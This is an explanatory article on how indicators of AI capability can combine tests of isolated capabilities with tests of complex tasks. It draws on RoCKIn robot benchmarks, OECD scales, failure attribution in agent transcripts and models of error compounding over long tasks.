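# Combining isolated-capability tests and complex-task tests in indicators of AI capability

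## Capability indicators and the two kinds of test they draw on

An indicator of AI capability is a published figure or level, or a small set of them, that summarises many test results for readers who won't look at the tests themselves. Economists have long published such figures for national economies, including the inflation and unemployment rates. AI indicators draw mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or assignments with a rule for marking the answers. Some benchmarks aim to test one ability at a time, such as recognising objects or knowing what words mean, while others set a whole piece of work that requires several abilities at once. Anyone who builds an indicator from both has to decide how to combine them, which is difficult because there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of test.

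### From a benchmark to an indicator

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They divide each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to write a short answer to each problem. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the key. The resulting score is the share of problems a model gets right, so 0.9 means nine right answers in ten. Concluding from this score that the model can reason mathematically requires a separate argument.

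A scale turns scores into meaningful positions, such as the grades in a music examination, each of which comes with a description of what a pupil at that grade can play. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published five-level AI scales in 2025 that likewise describe what a system at each level can do. An indicator is a reading on such a scale, published for outsiders.

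Statisticians and policy writers use "indicator" in nearly opposite senses. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls each benchmark score an indicator because it is an observable sign of an unobservable capability. In policy writing, an indicator is a summary of the scores.

Indicators condense test results that policymakers would otherwise struggle to use. *From PISA to AI* (OECD, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. According to the report, no one really knows whether this score means businesses can use o1 throughout the economy, or which human abilities the model can replicate. The score is precise, but a labour minister can do nothing with it. More scores of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the hundreds of existing benchmarks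 vary in quality and nobody has sorted them in a way that allows a comparison with human skills.

In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, Staneva describes the OECD project's goal of developing 5 to 10 measures that a non-expert could read like growth or inflation figures. The measures should cover every aspect of AI that matters for its large-scale effects, and the OECD should be able to repeat them at regular intervals. They should also compare AI with people, because without that comparison they support no conclusion about jobs or schooling. It is difficult to make the measures both easy to read and comprehensive, since five figures can hardly cover everything. Staneva proposes building each figure from many components, which interested users can still consult one by one. That is sensible, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the components and deciding how to combine them.

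Breaking AI down by work task would produce a long list. The OECD points out in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) that a modern economy involves thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks but a fairly small number of basic capabilities.

Capability indicators already have concrete uses. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, applies the label "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, and lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for identifying those capabilities. The OECD (2026) has mapped its own indicators to occupations to estimate how exposed each one is to AI. It found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision, a difference that a single overall figure for AI would have hidden.

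### Functionality benchmarks and task benchmarks

The clearest vocabulary for the two kinds of test, "functionality benchmarks" and "task benchmarks", comes from RoCKIn, a project funded by the European Commission that held robot competitions in Toulouse in 2014 and Lisbon in 2015. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) explains that in RoboCup@Home, an older contest for household robots, a robot could earn some of its navigation marks only after achieving another task, so the low navigation marks teams got did not show that their robots navigated badly. RoCKIn ran the two kinds of benchmark separately to avoid this problem.

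A functionality is a self-contained unit of capability that is too low-level to achieve any goal by itself. Guillaume Avrin, who evaluated AI systems at the French national metrology laboratory and brought the RoCKIn pair into the OECD's work, gives the example of self-localisation, a robot's ability to work out where it is. Almost every mobile robot needs this ability, but it isn't useful on its own. A task is an activity with a result that someone wants, such as finding and fetching an object. This requires self-localisation, mapping, navigation, obstacle avoidance, perception, object recognition and grasping.

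The household contest illustrates the difference. RoCKIn's organisers built a flat for an imaginary old lady called Granny Annie. For the functionality benchmark in object perception, they put ten randomly chosen objects, one after another, on a table in a fixed, known position. The robot had to name each object's class (a cup), then the particular instance (the black coffee mug), and work out how it was lying. Each team had four attempts, and the best one counted. In Toulouse the four ranked teams identified the class correctly in 90, 80, 70 and 30 per cent of cases.

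In the task benchmark "Catering to Granny Annie's comfort", the robot had to come into the room when she called, understand her request, operate the right household devices, and find and bring the right objects. Each achievement was scored yes or no, and a robot with more achievements always ranked above one with fewer. Bumping into the furniture or dropping something mattered only when robots were tied on achievements, and time mattered only if they were still tied after that. Hitting Granny Annie disqualified the robot.

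The two kinds of benchmark produce different kinds of result, which cannot simply be averaged. An object-perception score is a proportion, while a task result is a count of goals reached, with penalties to break ties. *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League* (Lima, Nardi and colleagues, 2016) reports that one scoring framework served for all the tasks, but each functionality needed its own metrics to reflect how it operates.

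Lima and colleagues also show how much work it takes to isolate a capability. Suppose a tester wants to know how well a robot grasps. If the robot has to drive to the table and find the item first, the grasp depends on where the navigation software stopped the robot and how accurately the vision software judged the item's shape. The tester can remove most of this dependence by placing the robot at a known spot and giving it exact data about the item. The result then depends "almost exclusively" on the grasping module. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and a test designer achieves it by supplying everything the other capabilities would have supplied.

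The same two kinds of test exist outside robotics. An isolated-capability test is designed so that its result depends as far as possible on one capability. A complex-task test sets an activity that is useful in itself and needs several capabilities together, usually over many steps. Amigoni and colleagues noted that their pair resembles an earlier distinction by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo between ability-oriented and task-oriented evaluation of AI. Avrin wanted evaluators to use both kinds of test, because a system can fail a task either because one component is weak or because its capabilities do not work together in the right order.

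Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain English. About 41 per cent used constructed tasks at least in part, such as made-up conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes. The articles they reviewed date from 2018 to 2024, so the share of real-world tasks may well have risen since. Artificial tests need not isolate a single ability, since 61 per cent of the benchmarks reviewed tested a combination of several.

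### Elliott's two dimensions

In 2021 Stuart Elliott of the OECD proposed a framework for sorting the tests that psychologists and computer scientists had recommended to the project. It classifies tests by whether they come from the study of people or from AI research, and by whether they assess single capabilities or complex tasks.

As Staneva restates it, the framework has three areas. At the bottom left are tests of single human skills, drawn from psychology and education. At the bottom right are tests from computer science, aimed at capabilities that human tests leave out. Real-world tasks form a single area across the top, whatever their origin. Elliott does not argue at length for combining them, but it makes sense because a task such as moving a patient or summarising a report is the same whether a person or a machine does it.

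The left-right dimension exists because every test is only a sample of what the test-taker can do. An examiner who sees an adult answer twenty reading questions also assumes common sense and many other abilities, which is usually safe with adults but not with machines. Staneva records the experts' worry that an AI system's high performance on one task does not imply an underlying ability that would carry over to others. AI systems therefore need to be tested on abilities that are rarely tested in adults, such as everyday common-sense reasoning or learning from a single example. Elliott called these "missing" capabilities, partly because AI systems lacked them in 2021 and partly because human tests skip them. What AI systems lacked in 2021 is a poor guide to what they lack now, but human tests still skip these capabilities.

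AI benchmarks and human examinations can each be narrow or realistic, although it is easy to think of the benchmarks as narrow and the examinations as realistic. Psychologists have spent a century designing human tests that isolate one ability, and RoCKIn's task benchmarks tested AI systems on whole activities.

### Four tests of language

Elliott illustrated the vertical dimension with four tests that all involve language, and they show that the two kinds of test differ only in degree.

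The vocabulary test at the bottom comes as close to measuring a single capability as a language test can, although the test-taker still has to understand the instructions.

Elliott put the Winograd schema, a question about pronouns from AI research, beside it. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The question appears to test one small skill, finding what a pronoun refers to. Its designers deliberately made it a much wider test by choosing sentences that grammar alone would not settle, so that a reader would need general knowledge, in this case about councils and protests. Language models later reached about 90 per cent on a standard set of 273 such questions, which surprised the people who had set the challenge, and researchers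 began asking for more probing tests. The high scores had not settled whether the models had the general knowledge that the questions were meant to require.

A PISA reading item from 2018 is higher up. It requires pupils to read three texts on space exploration and write a comment on its benefits. Pupils have to understand the texts, weigh them against each other and put an answer into words, but PISA still reports the result under reading. The item does not test dealing with other people, perceiving a physical scene or using one's hands.

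The last test, a work sample from the German examination for advanced manufacturing technicians, involves all of that. In an examination from 2017, candidates had six and a half hours to produce a working module of a disk separator from a functional description and a set of technical drawings. Examiners questioned them while they worked. Candidates still needed language to read the description and answer the examiners, but nobody could judge their command of it from the finished module.

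This series has no natural point where isolated-capability tests end and complex-task tests begin. The PISA item looks complex next to the vocabulary test and isolated next to the work sample. Staneva describes education tests in both ways, saying that they target single capabilities such as reading or mathematics and that they often mix language, reasoning and problem solving. Whoever builds an indicator therefore decides where to divide the tests, and another builder could reasonably divide them elsewhere.

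### What lies behind a score

If no test measures only one capability, then researchers must always infer capabilities from test results. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and three of their terms recur in the debate about indicators.

A latent capability is an ability that we cannot observe directly, so we infer it from a pattern of results. Kearns contrasts a person's height, which we can measure with a tape measure, with openness to experience, which a psychologist can only estimate from many imperfect questions. Similarly, we infer that a person is physically fit when their running time and their pulse rate after climbing stairs both suggest it.

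Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written exam on the highway code, for example, is a valid test of knowing the rules of the road but a poor test of driving. Bean and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the articles they reviewed presented evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark.

The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among many tests. Pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in reading and science too, so one number per pupil predicts much of the school report. AI systems show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations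 between every pair of six well-known benchmarks, though the correlation between a programming test and the MMLU-Pro exam is only 0.04. A general factor describes how scores vary across a group of systems, and it does not show that any one of them has a general ability. Kearns suspects that for language models the factor largely reflects size, since bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

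## The argument for measuring both, premise by premise

Avrin and Elliott both made the case for combining the two kinds of test in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). Avrin's laboratory had carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems since 2008, and he wanted results that would help engineers find the weak part of a robot. Elliott wanted measures for governments. Neither of them numbered his premises, but the argument they share has four:

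1. The tasks that people value need several capabilities working together.
2. A task score does not show which capability limited the result.
3. Evaluators can test the capabilities apart from one another.
4. A system can have every capability that a task needs, each at a sufficient level, and still fail the task.

An indicator therefore needs both kinds of test if it is meant to explain results as well as predict what a system will get done. But someone who only wants to know whether a robot can do one particular job could accept all four premises and run only the task test.

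The least controversial premise is that valued tasks need several capabilities. Avrin makes this part of the definition of a task, while Elliott says more cautiously that tasks "almost always" require complex combinations. Elliott's wording is better, because Avrin's own examples include exceptions. A system that looks up a fact in its memory needs little more than the ability to decide what to retrieve, whereas one that searches text for the same fact also has to recognise and understand words. A medical diagnosis may require recognition alone or reasoning as well. Where a useful task needs only one capability, a single test can measure both the capability and the task, so the argument for separate tests doesn't apply.

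Direct evidence also supports the claim that a system can fail a task despite having sufficient capabilities. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), for instance, robot skills that worked when tested alone became unreliable when chained together. The other two premises are more open to dispute.

### Four outcomes for a fetching robot

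Suppose an evaluator tests a robot on the seven functionalities that Avrin lists for finding and fetching an object, from self-localisation to grasping. The evaluator sets a pass mark for each one according to what fetching requires, then asks the robot to fetch a mug from the kitchen. The results can combine in four ways.

| Separate tests | Fetching task | What the evaluator may conclude | What remains open |
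|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | Done | The capabilities are sufficient and work together in this kitchen | Whether they would work together elsewhere |
| All passed | Failed | The robot probably has an integration failure | Whether the list left out a capability, or a pass mark was too low |
| One failed | Done | The robot did not need that capability, at that level, for this task | Whether it used a substitute or was lucky |
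| One failed | Failed | The weak capability is a likely cause | Whether repairing it would be enough |

The best justification for running both kinds of test is a robot that passes every separate test and then fails to bring the mug. Neither kind of test could reveal this integration failure by itself. But the diagnosis works by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of capabilities tested. If the mug is in a closed cupboard, the robot has to open a door, and door-opening is not among Avrin's seven functionalities.

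A subtler difficulty is that whether a failure counts as an integration failure depends on where the pass marks are set. An isolated grasping test starts the robot in exactly the right position, but in the real task the navigation software may stop it three centimetres off, and the grasp fails. One evaluator would call this an integration failure, because grasping and navigation both passed their tests. Another would say the grasping was never good enough, since fetching requires a grasp that tolerates small errors. They disagree only about where the pass mark should have been, not about what the robot did.

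The evaluator also has to rule out faults in the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this before attributing a failure to the system, because a broken software dependency or a malformed task can make a correct action look wrong. The evaluator changes one thing at a time, such as the environment or the agent, and checks whether the failure persists. With the robot, this could mean repeating the run in a different kitchen or testing a different robot in the same kitchen.

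When the robot fails both a separate test of a skill and a task that uses it, the weak skill may not be the only reason it failed the task. A robot that can't recognise mugs may also have got lost in the hall on its way to fetch one. The evaluator can check by telling the robot which object is the mug and running the task again. If it still fails to bring the mug back, poor recognition was not the only problem. *ATOM-Bench* (2026), a test of robot arms on real hardware, measures progress on elementary skills and on tasks that combine them, then calculates how much of the failure on the combined tasks can't be explained by weak elementary skills. A low figure means the skills themselves were weak, and a high one means the robot had learned the skills but could not combine them.

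### Ruling task success out and capabilities in

*RoCKIn@Home*, an account of the household robot contest, describes its functionality benchmarks as basic functionalities that every robot should have to complete the tasks. If such a capability really is necessary, a robot without it will fail, but a robot with it may still fail.

The contest's object-recognition scores, which ranged from 30 to 90 per cent, make this easier to see. Assume that fetching requires the robot to identify the object correctly, under the same conditions and with one attempt. The weakest team's robot can then fetch the right object in at most 30 per cent of runs, however well it drives and grasps. The best team's robot could succeed in anything from none of its runs to 90 per cent of them. More generally, if p₁, …, pₖ are a system's success rates on the k capabilities that a task requires, then

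P(task success) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ).

A system's weakest necessary capability limits how well it can do on a complex task. High scores on the separate tests raise that limit, but they don't guarantee any minimum level of success, because the system may fail to combine its capabilities.

The inequality can also be used to infer capabilities from task results. A robot that fetches the right object in 80 per cent of runs must recognise it in at least 80 per cent of them, unless it has some other way of finding it. Task success is therefore evidence that all seven capabilities, or adequate substitutes, are present. A failed run is much less informative because it shows only that at least one capability, or their integration, was inadequate in that run.

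Because of this asymmetry, a low score on a capability that a task clearly requires is a good reason to predict failure, even if nobody has run the task. A set of high scores supports only a much weaker prediction of success.

### Whether a transcript can replace separate tests

A task score does not show what went wrong, but evaluators can also study a record of the whole attempt. Amigoni and colleagues describe the data that RoCKIn's organisers planned to collect while a robot fetched things for Granny Annie, including the robot's true position, measured by motion-capture cameras, and the position it had calculated for itself. If the two diverged, an engineer could tell, without a separate localisation test, that the robot was lost. Only 52 of the 76 runs at the first contest produced complete records.

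Evaluators can also divide a task into checkpoints. RoCKIn's judges, for example, asked whether the robot had understood Annie's command and whether it had identified the right object. But a system often has to pass the early checkpoints to reach the later ones, so a robot that never understands the command gives the judges no evidence about how well it can grasp the object. RoboCup@Home had the same problem with its navigation marks.

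Language-model agents, which work through a task by writing messages and using software tools, leave a transcript of each step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several such agents worked together. They call an agent's mistake at a given step decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes meet this definition, they count the earliest, which is a reasonable convention but gives a failure with several causes only one label.

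Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on the labels, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were still unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can require specialist knowledge.

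Language models can do some of this work. In 2025 the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried named the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5 per cent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 per cent. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of problem to more recent models. On short transcripts, averaging 9 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67 per cent of cases and the right step in 51 per cent. On long transcripts, averaging 29 steps, it named the right agent more often (82 per cent) but the right step less often (36 per cent). Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, named the right step in 39 per cent of the long transcripts, but this difference means little because the percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 long transcripts, where it would amount to a single case.

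These figures will probably improve. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of smaller models and found that this activity held more information about the failing step than the models' answers did. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier identified the right step in 48 per cent of short transcripts, compared with 14 per cent for the best prompting method. Specialised procedures also help. The best one in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 50 per cent. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, usually came within a few steps of the right one, which may be close enough for an engineer.

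Finding the step where a system failed doesn't by itself show which capability was lacking. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the system gives a wrong count at step 19. DeFA traces the error to step 16, as the human labellers did. But the second agent might have misread the table, misunderstood which comparison the question called for, or lost track of a film halfway through. The obvious way to find out is to give that agent the table and ask about one thing at a time, which amounts to an isolated-capability test.

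Some researchers do use transcripts to infer which capabilities failed. For *OSReward* (2026), human annotators labelled failed attempts to operate a computer as errors of planning, action, perception or memory, often with more than one label per attempt. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a similar division for agents that navigate by sight and spoken or written directions. It checks each capability separately, then attributes the failure to one of the capabilities that did not pass. This works because the separate tests are built into the task, so it hardly shows that such tests are unnecessary.

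There are also failures whose cause cannot be determined by reading, however thorough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a chain in which outdated information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent does its own job properly by following the plan but writes faulty code as a result, and a checker notices only at the end. When the evidence fits several causes equally well, the book recommends recording the cause as unresolved.

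The premise therefore holds for a bare score and is weaker for a well-recorded task. Transcripts can reduce the number of separate tests an evaluator needs, since there is little point in testing localisation again if they show that the robot always located itself correctly. But a transcript only shows a capability at the level the task required. Picking a mug off an empty table gives no evidence of how the robot would manage on a cluttered one, whereas a separate test can add clutter until the robot fails.

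### Whether evaluators can test capabilities apart

Avrin argues from engineering practice that capabilities are separable. Designers traditionally build a robot from modules, each with its own function, and they have no reason to build two modules that do the same thing. An evaluator can therefore give a module an input and check its output.

End-to-end learning undermines this. Developers train one network to get from the raw input to the final output, without assigning functions to its parts. Avrin concedes that the boundaries between functions are "blurring" as a result, and that some evaluations become impossible. For example, an evaluator could score the component of an older dialogue system that picked out the names of people and places, but a system built end to end may have no such component.

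This is a good objection to testing capabilities by testing components, but it applies much less to tests of behaviour. An evaluator can still give the dialogue system a paragraph and ask it to list the people and places. Psychologists test people in the same way, and they can't separate a brain into modules either. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) distinguished white-box evaluation, which examines a system's program, from black-box evaluation, which considers only what the system does, and observed that black-box evaluation was becoming more common as AI systems grew more complex.

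An evaluator learns less from an isolated test of an end-to-end system than from one of a modular system. In a modular system, the component that passed the name test also picks out names during a conversation. The evaluator of an end-to-end system has to assume that whatever produced the list of names in the test will also operate when a customer asks for a table at a particular restaurant. That assumption may be false, and the way to check it is to give the system the full task. End-to-end learning therefore weakens the premise but gives evaluators another reason to use task tests.

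A second difficulty is that almost every test mixes abilities. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, names two ways a test can misrepresent what it is meant to measure. It can leave out part of the ability (construct underrepresentation) or let in something irrelevant (construct-irrelevant variance). Isolated tests are more prone to the first fault and complex tasks to the second. A vocabulary test omits most of what people do with language, while a fetching task used to measure grasping also measures driving.

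RoCKIn's contest treated speech understanding as one functionality, but recognising the words and working out the command are evidently different abilities. The organisers gave robots commands such as going to the living room, and scored how many words they got wrong, how many actions they identified ("go", "put") and how many of the things the action applied to ("living room", "jar"). In the first run, one team had a word error rate of 47 per cent, yet its robot identified 76 per cent of the actions and 28 per cent of the places and objects. In the third run, another team's robot identified 43 per cent of the actions with a word error rate of 75 per cent.

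Psychologists deal with this by comparing several tests that share one ability and differ in the others. Elliott points to factor analysis, the statistical method behind the general factor, as the tradition in which researchers have worked hardest to separate abilities this way. For the argument to work, evaluators only need to separate capabilities well enough to choose between explanations of a failure. RoCKIn's three speech measures meet that standard because they distinguish a robot that misheard a command from one that failed to interpret it.

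Different evaluators may also name the same ability differently. Avrin can't say whether a weeding robot that plans its movements to remove the most weeds in the least time is using mathematical reasoning, planning or navigation. This ambiguity complicates publishing separate figures for reasoning and navigation, but evaluators can still test whether the robot plans good routes.

The last difficulty concerns tests borrowed from people. A driving examiner can pass someone in under an hour because a person who copes with typical situations can usually cope with those in between. Avrin argues that AI behaviour is "non-convex", meaning that a system can perform well in two situations but fail in those between them. Developers of autonomous vehicles therefore run very long test campaigns. He thought this instability was probably due in part to how specialised AI systems were in 2021, so it may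 be less pronounced in today's general models. Still, evaluators who use a human test on a machine have to try more situations and check for abilities that people can be assumed to have. Separate testing therefore takes more work, but it is still possible.

### Getting round a weakness

The asymmetry between the two kinds of evidence depends on the task requiring the capability, and often it doesn't. Avrin writes that there is "no single combination of capabilities" for a given task. He expected AI systems to rely on memory and speed of calculation where people would use their hands and common sense. A robot that can't recognise a mug might read a label on the shelf, and one that can't grasp might push the mug onto a tray. Hernández-Orallo similarly notes that many of the most successful AI systems of his day solved problems in ways quite unlike a person's and with a lot of built-in knowledge.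 He adds that one could credit Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov to its research team.

A simple calculation shows how much substitutes matter. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a robot can or can't recognise mugs. A robot that can recognise them fetches the mug in 60 per cent of attempts, and one that can't does so in 5 per cent, by luck. If the robot succeeds once, the probability that it can recognise mugs rises from 50 to 92 per cent:

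0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92.

Now suppose the shelves have labels, so a robot that cannot recognise mugs still succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts. The same success then raises the probability that the robot can recognise mugs to only 60 per cent. Finishing a task is strong evidence of a capability only when the task is hard to do without it.

Tools can have large effects in practice. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) compared how AI agents performed physical tasks with and without a library of ready-made skills. The library raised success by 52 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 for Claude Opus 5 and 19 for Kimi K3. Asking whether one of these models "can" do the tasks makes little sense without specifying what it has to work with. If an evaluator tests capabilities without the library and tasks with it, the two results describe different systems, and comparing them in the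 four-way table would be a mistake. Even with the library, the models still differed in how they interpreted tasks and coordinated the skills.

So a missing capability counts against success only to the extent that the system has no other way of doing the task, and success shows only that the capability or a substitute is present. The difference between the capability and a substitute doesn't matter to someone who just wants the mug, but it does matter when the robot moves to a house without labelled shelves. A separate recognition test with the labels removed would show in advance that the robot relied on them.

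### The case for reporting capabilities only

One could accept much of this argument and still leave tasks out of an indicator. The OECD built its scales around capabilities because there are so many work tasks and because most tasks mix several skills, which a new AI technique may affect quite differently. A figure for "writing a market report", for example, would combine progress in language with progress in reasoning and show neither clearly. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale based on them should outlast any particular set of tasks.

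Hernández-Orallo argues that task tests suit specialised systems and ability tests suit general ones, because the point of a general system is to solve problems it has never faced. No task test can cover work that nobody has thought of yet. *Just aware enough* (2026) adds that evaluators who rely on task results alone may focus on isolated successes and miss the competences that help a system cope with change. This argument has become stronger since 2014 because the leading AI models are now general systems.

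This is a convincing argument against trying to list every task, but an indicator could sample a few dozen. The sample is needed because inferring performance on unfamiliar tasks from capabilities is a prediction, and the only way to test such predictions is to make some and then run the tasks. This check would be unnecessary if systems with sufficient capabilities always finished the work. But the OECD itself says that some of its scales highlight how narrow, lower-level capabilities may not be easy to integrate into one system that performs well generally. A strong general factor might make the check less informative, though that depends on how closely the two kinds of score agree.

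The OECD's reasons justify organising an indicator by capabilities, since readers can follow nine scales but not nine thousand tasks. The sampled tasks then test whether the scales predict what they should.

### The case for reporting tasks only

The opposite view starts from the fact that nobody employs a system for its capabilities. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes how the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell applied this idea to hiring in 1968. They objected to treating tests as signs of an applicant's underlying predispositions and preferred samples of the work itself, on the principle that past performance is the best guide to future performance. Under their approach, an employer would look through the applicant's experience for examples of what the job requires and set a simulation if there were none. A work sample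 is part of what the employer wants to predict, so the prediction depends on fewer inferences that can go wrong.

The case is arguably stronger for machines. Lists of capabilities come largely from the study of people and may divide a machine's abilities in the wrong places. A task test avoids this problem because it specifies the goal but not the method, so a system that reaches the goal in an unusual way gets full credit. Task tests also work equally well on end-to-end and modular systems.

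But a work sample supports predictions about similar work. Wernimont and Campbell wanted to predict how an applicant would do in a job whose requirements the employer already knew, while readers of an indicator want to know about thousands of jobs that nobody has sampled. To argue that success at fetching mugs predicts success at stocking shelves, one has to say what the two jobs have in common, and the natural answer is that both require navigation, object recognition and grasping. So someone who reports only task results will need a list of capabilities when a reader asks about a task that wasn't tested.

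Task results alone are also a poor guide to what AI systems will be able to do next. If AI systems fail at a hundred tasks, they may lack a single capability that all the tasks require, in which case one advance could make all hundred possible, or they may fail for a hundred unrelated reasons. Elliott hoped that measures of missing capabilities would give governments early warning, which a list of failed tasks can't do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that understanding when and why models fail is often much more important than ranking them by a single number, though such a ranking is easy to act on.

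The tasks-only view remains right for a buyer who needs a robot for one job. A care home that wants a robot to fetch things should watch it fetch things there, and can leave the recognition scores to the manufacturer. The view is also right that the task result should prevail when the two kinds of test conflict. If a robot's separate scores all suggest that it can fetch the mug but it repeatedly fails in a fair test, then it can't yet fetch the mug, and the evaluator should recheck the list of capabilities and the pass marks to find out what they missed.

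## Why sufficient capabilities do not guarantee a finished task

A task can be difficult because it is long, needs many capabilities, or has parts that are hard to coordinate. A system that did well on every isolated-capability test can still fail for any of these reasons. Only some of these failures are integration failures, and an evaluator who treats all complex tasks alike can't tell which.

### Length, breadth and coordination

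Adding ten thousand two-digit numbers by hand is a very long task that requires few abilities. Anyone who can add and keep their place can do each step, yet few people would get the total right at the first attempt. The question "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" takes only a few seconds to answer but requires a wider range of abilities. The reader has to understand the question, remember that Mary Shelley wrote the book and that she was born in 1797, and connect the two facts.

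Long tasks often need a lot of coordination, but length alone doesn't create that need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. Debugging a complicated program requires more coordination because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An early mistake in debugging can also spoil all the work that follows, whereas a wrong answer to one mathematics problem doesn't affect the others.

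### The simplest model of a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on. Therefore

P(task success) = pⁿ.

If errors are independent, a system that gets 95 per cent of steps right will finish a 20-step task in about 36 per cent of attempts, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The weakest-capability limit, which does not assume independence, puts the maximum at 95 per cent.

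To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln s / ln p.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that this formula, usually cited as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, also means that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a system can manage. When p is close to 1, the 50 per cent length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the manageable task ten times longer, but a 100-question test of single steps would barely register the difference,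 since the weaker system makes one mistake on average and the stronger one usually makes none.

The term "integration failure" fits best when a system does worse than this formula predicts from its separate scores. If a system scores 95 per cent on single steps and fails most 20-step tasks, its parts may still be working together as well as they work alone. In that case, the evaluator set the pass mark for single steps too low, because a system needs about 99.5 per cent accuracy on each step to finish nine 20-step tasks in ten.

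### Repairs, unequal steps and errors that spread

The model assumes that mistakes are final, but a system can often repair them. If it notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95 per cent and r at 80 per cent, the effective rate is 99 per cent, and success over 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 per cent. The ability to check and correct its own work can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in first-try accuracy, but a test that marks single answers does not measure this ability.

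Steps also differ in difficulty. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on nineteen steps and 43 per cent of the time on one has about the same overall success rate, 36 per cent, as a system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on all twenty. An engineer could repair the first system by fixing one step, but would need to make the second more reliable at every step.

Sinha and colleagues found that language models' mistakes can lead to further mistakes, which conflicts with the assumption of independence. Their task required neither planning nor outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the new total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost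 perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the simple model, this would mean an accuracy of about 95 per cent at every step, including the first, but the first turn was almost perfect, so accuracy was falling as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts separately. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, stayed near perfect over long runs. When the models received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it was lower still when they also had to look up the numbers. This is a very clear integration failure, because the full task adds only the need to carry a result forward while doing both lookup and addition.

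To find out why accuracy fell, the experimenters put a chosen share of wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes a model made at turn 100. Larger size removed the difficulty of handling a long record, since models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the record was clean, but even these models got worse when it contained errors. Deleting older turns helped, and was possible in this task because only the latest total matters.

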